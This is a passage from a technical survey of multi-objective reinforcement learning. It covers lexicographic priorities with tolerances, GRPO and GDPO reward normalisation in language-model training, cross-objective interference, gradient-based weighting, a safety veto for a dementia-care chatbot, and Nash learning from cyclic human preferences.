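A designer may care about one objective so much more than another that no gain in the second seems to justify a loss in the first. A lexicographic objective ranks policies by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties, much as a dictionary uses the second letter only when the first letters match. In *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998) recommended such methods for using a further criterion to choose among several optimal solutions.

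This is the tie-breaking problem from the second section. In a finite MDP, a small enough bonus for the second objective would make the same policies optimal. But Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward reproduces the full lexicographic ranking of policies, except in special cases such as two rewards that always agree.

Strict priorities do not give the hospital what it wants, because the lower-priority objective only breaks ties, and here there are none. If safety comes first, the robot always drives slowly, since even one fast trip is less safe, and if speed comes first, it always drives fast.

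When ties do exist, learning errors can hide them. Two actions with a true value of 10 might have estimates of 10.02 and 9.97, and the second objective would then have no influence. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses a tolerance $\tau$. The agent keeps every action whose estimated value on the first objective is within $\tau$ of the best, then filters the remaining actions the same way on the second objective, and so on. The 1998 algorithm is the special case $\tau = 0$.

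Suppose the robot can choose among three routes, with higher values better:

| Route | Safety | Speed | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 9.9 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 5 |

With $\tau = 0.05$, only A is safe enough. With $\tau = 0.2$, A and B are both safe enough, and the robot takes B because it is faster. With $\tau = 1.5$, all three are, and it takes C. Choosing B gives up only 0.1 of safety but loses all the battery value. Skalse and colleagues explain that a tolerance can have an arbitrarily large effect on the third objective and those below it.

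Small losses also add up over time, so the return on the first objective can fall short of the best by up to $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. In the corridor problem, if safety is the negative of cost, a fast trip is worth 1 less than a slow one. The robot therefore always drives slowly when $\tau$ is below 1 and fast when $\tau$ is 1 or more, and no value of $\tau$ makes it drive fast on 30% of trips. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\tau = 1$, it incurs a total cost of 10, which equals the bound of $1/(1-0.9)$.

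A tolerance can apply to whole policies. If the robot may choose any policy whose average cost is within 0.3 of the lowest possible, the fastest such policy drives fast 30% of the time. The policy-gradient algorithms of Skalse and colleagues use this kind of tolerance. They optimise the first objective, then use Lagrange multipliers to keep later training within a tolerance $\tau$ of that result. The tolerance shrinks towards zero during training, so the final policy should satisfy the strict priority.

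The version that stores Q-values provably converges if the tolerance $\tau$ is positive but smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions. Taken literally, this condition excludes exact ties, the case in which the second objective matters, but the proof seems to need only that $\tau$ is smaller than every non-zero gap. The designer rarely knows these gaps in advance. Reducing the tolerance over time can help, but if it shrinks faster than the errors in the estimates, the agent may discard an action that is truly tied for best.

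### Choosing between a weight, a limit and a priority

A weight requires the designer to know how much speed is worth one unit of danger. A limit requires her to say how much danger is acceptable, on a scale where the numbers mean something. With a priority she needs only an order and a tolerance, which is useful when she wants the safest possible behaviour but doesn't know how safe the agent can be. (She could also pay for speed only on trips that pass a safety check, an approach that the next section covers.)

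Suppose the corridor becomes so crowded that even a slow trip costs 0.4, while a fast one still costs 1. No policy can now meet the limit of 0.3:

| Method | Policy in the original corridor | Policy in the crowded corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | Always fast if $\lambda < 1$, always slow if $\lambda > 1$ | Always fast if $\lambda < 1.67$, always slow if $\lambda > 1.67$ |
| Average cost at most 0.3 | Fast 30% of the time | None is permitted |
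| Strict priority for safety | Always slow | Always slow |
| Average cost within 0.3 of the lowest | Fast 30% of the time | Fast 50% of the time |

A fixed weight gives no warning that the situation has become too dangerous. A robot with $\lambda = 1.2$ even switches from slow to fast driving, because slow trips have lost part of their safety advantage. A tolerance measured from the lowest possible cost also permits more fast trips than before, because that minimum has risen to 0.4.

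Under the Lagrangian method, the multiplier keeps growing when no policy meets the limit. The robot ends up always driving slowly, which is also the best policy in Skalse and Abate's ranking. But with $\eta = 0.1$, the multiplier rises by 0.01 in each round of slow driving and is above 11 after 1,000 rounds. If the corridor then clears, the robot keeps driving slowly for about 350 rounds, until the multiplier falls back to 1. Capping the multiplier would shorten this delay. An infinite penalty for exceeding the budget works worse here, because if every policy eventually exceeds it, they all tie at minus infinity.

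A designer who knows the transitions can check beforehand whether a limit is achievable, using a linear programme if all the costs share one discount factor. Szepesvári explains that the check becomes NP-hard if the designer allows only deterministic policies. The designer may have good reasons for that restriction, since a decision that depended on a random number is difficult to justify.

Strict priorities always produce a policy, but it may not be safe. Skalse and colleagues trained several algorithms to drive a simulated car through a busy intersection, with a reward of 10 for reaching the destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. With every algorithm, the car collided about as often as one that acted at random. The lexicographic versions still learned to earn more reward, which the paper describes as failing gracefully. For a designer who put safety first, a car that reaches its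 destination more often but collides about as often may be worse than a training run that reports failure.

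## Correctness and format: adding several rewards in language model training

A language model that calls tools, such as a calendar or a search engine, has to choose the right call and write it in a format that a program can read. A developer can train the model on the sum of two rewards, one for a correct call and one for the correct format. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a popular training algorithm discards information when it converts these totals into updates. A weighted sum already misses some trade-offs, and this loss is an additional problem.

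### How GRPO scores a group of responses

The algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It follows the training step described in the first section, which compares a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, but it also divides by the group's standard deviation. If $R_i$ is the sum of a response's rewards, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

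GRPO also caps how much one update can gain from changing a probability.

Comparing responses within a group removes the need for a learned value function, which older algorithms such as PPO use.

Suppose the group has two responses whose totals differ by $D$. Each total lies $D/2$ from the mean, and the standard deviation (dividing by $G-1$) is $D/\sqrt{2}$. The advantages are therefore −0.7071 and 0.7071, whatever the value of $D$. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce the same advantages, although with totals of 0 and 2 one response meets both goals and the other meets neither.

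### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues' alternative, GDPO, normalises each reward on its own in this way and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of reward $k$. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before that step, with equal weights, the second of two responses gets these advantages:

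| First response | Second response | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal met | Correct only | 0.7071 | 0.7071 |
| Neither goal met | Both | 0.7071 | 1.4142 |
| Correct only | Both | 0.7071 | 0.7071 |
| Correct only | Format only | 0 | 0 |

The two parts of the GDPO advantage cancel when two equally weighted rewards trade off exactly, as in the last row, where each response meets one goal and misses the other. The same happens with three responses when the first reward is (1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1). The first normalises to (0.577, 0.577, −1.155) and the second to (−0.577, −0.577, 1.155), so the sum is zero for every response. Liu and colleagues write that separate normalisation would give non-zero advantages in this case, but with equal weights it does not.

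GDPO can give different advantages to responses with equal total rewards when at least one response in the group meets both goals or neither. Suppose one of four responses is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and the last is wrong and badly formatted. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.5 each. GDPO gives the correct one 0.63 and the two well-formatted ones 0.37 each, because correctness is rarer than good formatting in this group.

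*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for rewards that can take any value. If the other responses in the group stay fixed, GRPO's advantage for a response depends only on its total reward, while the advantage computed by normalising each reward separately can also depend on how that total is split between the rewards.

Liu and colleagues also count how many different sets of advantages each method can produce, and GDPO produces far more. This is weak evidence by itself, because extra distinctions help only if they match differences the developer cares about.

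### Weights that change from prompt to prompt

Dividing each reward by its standard deviation across the responses to a prompt changes how much the reward counts. If a fraction $p$ of responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a reward with weight $w$ has an effective weight of $w/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Suppose correctness and format both have a weight of 1, and 10% of responses to a prompt are correct while 50% are well formatted. Correctness then has an effective weight of 3.3 and format 2, so a correct but badly formatted response scores higher than a wrong but well-formatted one. On a prompt where the two percentages are swapped, the wrong response scores higher. A weighted sum with fixed weights can't produce both rankings.

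GRPO divides the total reward by a single number for each prompt, so the rewards keep their relative weights within a prompt. But the division changes how much each prompt counts, so the updates generally do not follow the gradient of the expected reward, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out.

For rewards of 0 or 1, we can work out what GDPO maximises instead. In large groups, and leaving aside the cap on updates, the average push from one reward on one prompt is

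$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\big).$$

GDPO therefore increases a weighted sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over all rewards and prompts. This term is steepest when $p$ is near 0 or 1, so training puts the most emphasis on rewards that the model almost never or almost always earns. If every response earns exactly one of two equally weighted rewards, their success rates add up to 1 and the sum equals $\pi$ under every policy, so all policies again tie exactly.

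The division also inflates small tie-breaking bonuses. If two responses are both correct and one earns an extra 0.001 for brevity, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071, the same as if one were right and the other wrong. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes this problem with a small discount for long reasoning, which diverted training from hard problems towards shortening answers that were already correct. The paper's remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the division also makes updates noisier on prompts where rewards vary little.

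But summing the rewards without normalising them separately also biases training. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which proposed separate normalisation before GDPO did, shows that GRPO gives the most weight to whichever reward has the highest variance. A developer who adds a score from 0 to 100 to one from 0 to 1 will mostly train the model on the first.

### Results on tool calling, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues first trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 tool-calling examples, with four responses per prompt. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. These are averages over five training runs, tested on a standard tool-calling benchmark:

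| Model | Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| | GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| | GRPO without the division | 29.26 | 0 |
| | GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| | GRPO | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| | GDPO | 40.87 | 82.23 |

GDPO did better on both goals, though the differences were small for the larger model. Because the two rewards had different ranges, some of the gain may come from giving format more weight rather than from keeping more information.

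Without GRPO's division, totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) get different advantages, but the model trained this way never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The difference in scale between the two rewards may also have contributed. When all four calls are equally correct, the division scales a difference in format up to the usual size, and without it the format reward stays small compared with the correctness reward.

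In the mathematics experiment, both rewards were 0 or 1, one for a correct answer and one for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The team trained three models on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per prompt. The largest gains were on AIME, a difficult competition for school students:

| Model | Measure (%) | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
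| | Too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| | Too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| | Too long | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO's accuracy was 6.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's for the smallest model and 2.3 points higher for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. All the trained models were less accurate on AIME than before training, so GDPO reduced the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers but did not eliminate it. Across the five mathematics benchmarks and three models, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons, and its accuracy was higher in ten and tied in one. For the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 of the 500 training steps, so the size of the gap depends partly on when training stops.

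The coding experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 problems. With rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

Other teams have had mixed results. Ye and colleagues found that separate normalisation improved image captions, and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) found that it raised both rewards in image generation, whereas training on either reward alone lowered the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists four attempts, none of which beat a single reward that counted secondary goals only for correct answers. One attempt ran out of memory, so the failures may be due more to the implementations than to the method.

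### Why a smaller weight may not protect correctness

In the mathematics experiment, the smallest model learned within about 100 steps to keep its responses short, and its accuracy dropped at first. One remedy is to give length less weight, which Liu and colleagues tried on the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the weight for correctness at 1 and set the weight for length to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect on how often AIME responses exceeded the length limit, but at 0.25 they exceeded it clearly more often.

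For GDPO, simple arithmetic can explain part of this. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct, and one of those 8 is the only response over the limit. Being the only failure, it gets a normalised length score of −3.75, while its correctness score is only 0.97. The table compares its advantage with that of a short wrong response:

| Weight of length | Correct but too long | Wrong but short |
|---|---|---|
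| 1 | −2.78 | −0.72 |
| 0.75 | −1.84 | −0.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.91 | −0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.91 |

The correct response comes out ahead only at the lowest weight. Under GRPO it would come out ahead at any weight below 1, yet in the experiment GRPO was just as slow to respond to the weights. Liu and colleagues' own explanation is that a model tends to maximise whichever reward is easier, almost regardless of the weights.

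### Paying the easier reward only when the harder one is met

A conditional reward gives credit for the easier goal only if the response meets the harder one. For example, a short response earns the length reward only if its answer is correct.

Suppose long reasoning solves a hard problem 30% of the time and short reasoning 5%. With separate rewards of 1 each for correctness and brevity, long reasoning earns 0.3 on average and short reasoning earns $0.05 + 1 = 1.05$. With the conditional reward, which counts brevity only when the answer is right, short reasoning earns $0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1$, less than the 0.3 for long reasoning.

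The results on AIME for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 55.4% before training, were:

| Length reward | Method | Correct (%) | Too long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For any short response | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| For short correct responses | GRPO | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| | GDPO | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With the conditional reward, GDPO made the model more accurate than before training but also led to more overlong responses. Lowering the weight of the length reward now also steadily weakened the model's adherence to the length limit.

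Liu and colleagues overstate the effect of a conditional reward when they write that it forces the model to maximise the more important goal first. If long reasoning succeeds 70% of the time and short reasoning 60%, the average conditional reward is 0.7 for long reasoning and 1.2 for short, so the model still learns to reason briefly, even though it is wrong more often. When every response to a prompt is wrong, the conditional reward does not distinguish short responses from long ones.

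*LANG* (2026) uses a stricter version that gives a reward of 1 only if the answer, format and language are all correct, and 0 otherwise. Success on one goal then can't make up for failure on another, but a response that fails on one goal gets the same reward as a response that fails on all three.

### When one objective improves and another gets worse

Separate normalisation still combines the rewards into one advantage, so, as *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues, conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, study when this happens. They consider a small update with a KL penalty towards the current policy, which multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta s}$ and rescales, where $s$ is the response's combined score and $\eta$ is the step size. Differentiating the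 average of reward $r_m$ at $\eta = 0$ gives

$$\text{change in the average of } r_m \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s).$$

Training improves an objective if responses with higher combined scores also tend to do better on that objective, meaning that the covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$ between the objective's reward $r_m$ and the combined score $s$ is positive. If the covariance is negative, training makes the objective worse. When $s$ is a weighted sum of the rewards, $\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$ is the sum of $r_m$'s covariances with all the rewards, including $r_m$ itself, each multiplied by that reward's weight.

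Suppose half of a model's responses are correct but long and unclear, and the other half are wrong but short and clear. If accuracy, brevity and clarity have a weight of 1 each, the covariance of accuracy with the combined score is $0.25 - 0.25 - 0.25 = -0.25$. A training step of size $\eta = 0.1$ lowers the share of correct responses from 50% to 47.5%. The developer would have to give accuracy a weight above 2 to reverse the decline.

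Lu and Jiang trained three models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics with these three objectives. They compared ten ways of combining the objectives, including one of their own. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved. 19 of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Interference depended heavily on the model. 18 of the 19 runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models, while on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, eight of the ten methods improved all three objectives.

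They also trained one of the Qwen2.5 models on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5%, compared with 35.9% when trained on an equally weighted sum of all three rewards. This supports their view that most of the loss came from combining the objectives rather than from unstable training.

The covariance was a less reliable warning sign. On an instruction-following task, helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of prompts and ended slightly below where it started. But in the mathematics runs, accuracy fell from about 50% to 36% even though its covariance was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang explain that the formula describes a single small training step, not the final result of training.

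The COVER method tracks a running average of each reward's covariance with the training signal. It raises a reward's weight whenever that average is below a target, and never lowers it. With the highest target tested for the accuracy reward, one Qwen2.5 model's final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while its brevity score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. Its accuracy was still well below that from training on accuracy alone.

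At the target values that helped most, the covariance never reached them, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. A simple schedule that increased this weight over time might have worked as well. COVER also failed to prevent a collapse in summarisation, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and coverage of the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

### Weights based on gradients

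Another approach is to find an update that improves every objective at once. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) computes a separate gradient for each objective, then combines them using weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. Unless the combined gradient is zero, a small step along it improves all the objectives.

If two objectives have gradients of (3, 0) and (0, 1), MGDA gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.9, for a combined gradient of (0.3, 0.9). Both objectives then improve at the same rate, 0.9. The objective with the smaller gradient gets most of the weight, even if its gradient is small because there is little left to improve. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore first scales each gradient to length 1. In this example, the weights become equal, and the first objective improves three times as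 fast as the second.

They tested this method, GAPO, on helpfulness and harmlessness with Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
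| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 |

These scores came from the same reward models used in training, but GAPO also beat Safe RLHF when GPT-4o was the judge. Li and colleagues suspect that Safe RLHF did little to improve harmlessness because the starting model already nearly met the method's safety limit. Such a limit is meant to have no further effect once the model meets it, so the comparison partly reflects the methods' different goals.

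In Lu and Jiang's tests, by contrast, accuracy on one Qwen2.5 model fell 42 points from its peak under MGDA, more than under any other method. MGDA guarantees an improvement in every objective only for small steps with exact gradients, but in training the gradients are estimated from samples. Computing a full gradient for each objective also takes a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues use only the network's last layer to choose the objectives' weights.

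Several methods adjust GDPO's advantages during training. *SAW* (2026) changes their weights by training stage, after finding that correctness levelled off early on the tool-calling task while format was still changing. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shifts weight away from rewards that the model has nearly maximised. *GD²PO* (2026) filters out responses whose separate advantages strongly conflict. This reduces cancellation, but it can remove a correct answer in the wrong format, even when that is the only correct answer in the group.

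### Safety as one reward among five

Interference matters more when one reward is for safety. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to talk to simulated dementia patients. Five rewards covered progress on the care task, the manner of care, the patient's final state, changes in distress and resistance during the conversation, and safety. They object to GDPO because a conversation with a safety violation can still have a positive advantage if it does well enough on the other four rewards.

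If one conversation in a group of ten is unsafe, its normalised safety score is −3. With equal weights, a score of +1 on each of the other four rewards outweighs that. If five of the ten are unsafe, each scores only −1 on safety, and if all ten are, each scores 0, so the penalty for an unsafe conversation shrinks as unsafe conversations become more common.

T²-GRPO takes safety out of the sum. It replaces the advantage of any unsafe conversation with −16, regardless of its other scores. The advantages of safe conversations come from rankings within the group and lie between −5 and 5, so an unsafe conversation always has a lower advantage than a safe one. The penalty stays the same even when the whole group is unsafe.

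| Training | Quality of care (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 11.5 |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6 |
| GDPO with the safety veto | 0.72 | 2.8 |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 0.82 | 6.8 |
| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 2.1 |

The veto accounts for most of the reduction in violations. Adding it to GDPO alone slightly lowered the quality of care, but it caused no measurable drop in T²-GRPO, which also gives feedback on each turn of the conversation. The patients were simulated and another AI model judged the conversations, so the figures may not carry over to real care. The veto applies only to violations that the safety judge detects during training. If the judge misses a violation, the conversation keeps its full advantage, and training may make that violation more likely.

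## Comparisons that form a cycle: learning from preferences without a single score

Three equally large groups of people rank three possible answers from a language model. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle.

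Each person's ranking in this example is transitive, and the cycle appears only when we combine the groups' preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the same structure, using three individual raters in place of the groups. One person's preferences can also form a cycle if they compare answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity and pick whichever wins on two of the three.

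The majority's preferences break the transitivity axiom from the section on the same-direction task. Developers usually fit a score anyway, but no score can match these preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ has a score $r(y)$ and that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

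$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, gives the higher-scoring option odds of two to one. Chess ratings work the same way. To train a reward model, developers adjust a neural network until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible, then use the scores as the reward.

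Suppose the data contain $n_{AB}$ comparisons of A with B, and so on for the other pairs. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero for each score gives

$$n_{AB}\left[\tfrac{2}{3} - \sigma(r_A - r_B)\right] = n_{BC}\left[\tfrac{2}{3} - \sigma(r_B - r_C)\right] = n_{CA}\left[\tfrac{2}{3} - \sigma(r_C - r_A)\right].$$

Each bracket is the amount by which the model underestimates a majority. If every pair is compared the same number of times, the only solution gives all three answers the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, although people favour one side by two to one. Every policy that chooses among the three answers is optimal under these scores.

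With unequal numbers, the scores separate. The table gives the solutions, shifted so that they average zero:

| Comparisons A–B, B–C, C–A | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All tied |
| 200, 100, 100 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0 | A, C, B |
| 100, 100, 50 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.17 | A, B, C |
| 100, 100, 0 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | A, B, C |
| 100, 0, 100 | 0 | −0.69 | 0.69 | C, A, B |

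The people and their opinions are the same in every row, so the rankings differ only because the developer asked about different pairs. In the fourth row, the model predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, but two thirds prefer C. Training then magnifies the differences between the scores. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, the scores in the second row produce a policy that gives A about 75% of the time and B about 5%.

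The language model usually writes the answers that people compare. Munos and colleagues prove that if Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce the preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on how often each answer appears in the data. Suppose the model gives A half of the time and B and C a quarter each. The pairs A–B and A–C are then each twice as common as B–C, and the scores are 0.17 for C, 0 for A and −0.17 for B. C scores highest because it beats A, the most common answer. If the developer trains the model towards C and collects new comparisons, B will score highest in the next round, and A in the round after that.

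### The von Neumann winner

The alternative is to drop the score and treat the choice of policy as a game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy gives an answer, and a randomly chosen person says which answer is better. The developer wants the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) defines a solution called a von Neumann winner, which is a policy, possibly randomized, that has at least a 50% chance of being preferred to any other policy.

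Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that the policy gives answers A, B and C. Against an opponent who always gives A, the policy gains when it gives C and loses the same amount when it gives B, so it needs $c \ge b$ to at least break even. Against B it needs $a \ge c$, and against C it needs $b \ge a$. All three hold only if the probabilities are equal, so the von Neumann winner gives each answer one third of the time. No Markov reward can make this policy the only optimal one, because the policy is random.

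A von Neumann winner always exists, because John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies and the game is symmetric, so neither player can have an advantage. If one answer beats every other, the von Neumann winner always gives that answer. If a Bradley–Terry score explains the preferences, the von Neumann winner is also the policy with the highest expected score, as long as the developer can choose any policy.

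The game also handles duplicates better. Suppose the language model has two ways to word answer A. Comparing all four texts equally often doubles the number of comparisons that involve A, which puts C first, as above. The von Neumann winner splits A's third between the two wordings and leaves B and C unchanged. Dudík and colleagues consider this a major advantage over rules that count victories, because a large set of policies is likely to contain many duplicates.

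The result may not be fair. If the groups make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population, A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The von Neumann winner then gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. The third group's favourite appears twice as often as the second group's, even though the two groups are the same size.

### Nash learning from human feedback

When both players use a von Neumann winner, neither can gain by changing policy if the other does not, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to study learning from human feedback in this form. Munos and colleagues applied it to language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers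 the first. This model can represent preferences that form a cycle. With enough data, its estimate for a pair also does not depend on how often that pair appeared, so a developer can keep the model and add to it in later rounds.

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is to let the policy play against itself and make each answer more likely in proportion to how often it beats the current policy. This fails in the three-answer case. In very small steps, the update is

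$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_i = P(i \succ p) - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The three right-hand sides always add up to zero, so the product $p_A\, p_B\, p_C$ never changes. The product is largest when all three probabilities are equal, so a policy that starts anywhere else can never reach that point. It cycles instead, much like the robot's policy and multiplier in the section on safety limits. Each probability averages one third over a full cycle, but a developer would have to store many past policies to use that average.

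The algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, Nash-MD, adds a pull towards a reference policy $\mu$. Each player pays a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, which makes the equilibrium unique. Every update has two steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy, to get $\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \mu(y)^{\eta\tau}$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
2. Make each answer more likely according to how often it beats that mixture: $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)\big)$.

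With step sizes that shrink over time, the latest policy converges, so there is no need to store old ones. After $T$ updates, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. This guarantee is loose, since for $\tau = 0.1$ the bound reaches 0.01 only after about 80,000 updates.

The penalty also moves the equilibrium, which now satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \mu(y)\, \exp\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau\big).$$

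This has the same form as the optimum for a KL-penalized reward, with the chance of winning in place of the reward. If the reference policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the equilibrium probabilities for $\tau = 0.1$ are about 0.60, 0.17 and 0.22. For $\tau = 0.01$ they are close to equal, at about 0.36, 0.30 and 0.34.

For neural networks, the team used a version that samples one response from the current policy and one from a mixture of the current and initial policies. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. The table shows how often each model beat one trained on an ordinary reward model. A mixture weight of 0 means the policy plays against itself, and a weight of 1 means it always plays against the initial policy.

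| Weight of the initial model in the opponent | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against reward-based training (%) | 48.9 | 59.8 | 51.9 | 56.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 | 28.4 | 14.8 |

A policy that trains only against a fixed opponent learns to beat that opponent and little else. The best mixtures did better than reward-based training, but Munos and colleagues caution that this does not prove their approach is superior, because the preference model and the reward model may have differed in quality and they did not tune the settings thoroughly.

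### Self-play preference optimisation

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proves that one player is enough to find a von Neumann winner. Two copies of the same algorithm that start from the same policy would receive mirror-image feedback and make identical updates, so the second copy is redundant. The paper's method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), samples several attempts from the current policy, compares them with one another, and rewards each attempt by the share of comparisons it wins. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then use these rewards to update the policy.

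If a policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% of the time each, the rewards are 0.50 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.57 for C. Once C becomes common, its reward falls. The reward is still one number per attempt, but it changes with the policy, so it does not define a fixed ranking.

The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies produced during training. For a single choice among three answers, about 7,000 rounds are enough to ensure that no other policy beats this average more than 55% of the time. When one policy clearly beats all others, SPO converges faster.

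In the first experiment, three simulated populations with different rankings chose among three options. SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly for a range of population sizes. The baseline, which trained a reward model and kept updating it with fresh comparisons, typically ended up always choosing one option.

The other experiments used simulated robots. In one, a four-legged robot moved on a flat surface divided into wedges, like a pizza, and ending in one wedge lost to ending in the next. During training, the robot's end position moved round in full circles. This is correct on average, but at any one moment the policy favoured a particular direction. When an ordinary reward determined the preferences, SPO did as well as the reward model or better, and it coped better with a limit that applied only to the last quarter of each run. But when Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the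 comparisons at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, because a reward model averages out such errors. They did not test language models.

### How often cycles occur

These methods matter most if cycles are common. If a large crowd ranked three answers at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle about 9% of the time. Real people agree more than that on some questions, which makes cycles less likely, but larger sets of answers offer more chances for a cycle.

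Dudík and colleagues compared 136 ways of ranking pages in web search, using simulated users who click on results. The chance that one ranking method beat all the others fell quickly as they compared more methods. But the cycles were small. In over a million random subsets of the methods, the von Neumann winner never mixed more than five methods and usually used one or three. Because the clicks were simulated, these figures are weak evidence of how people judge a chatbot.

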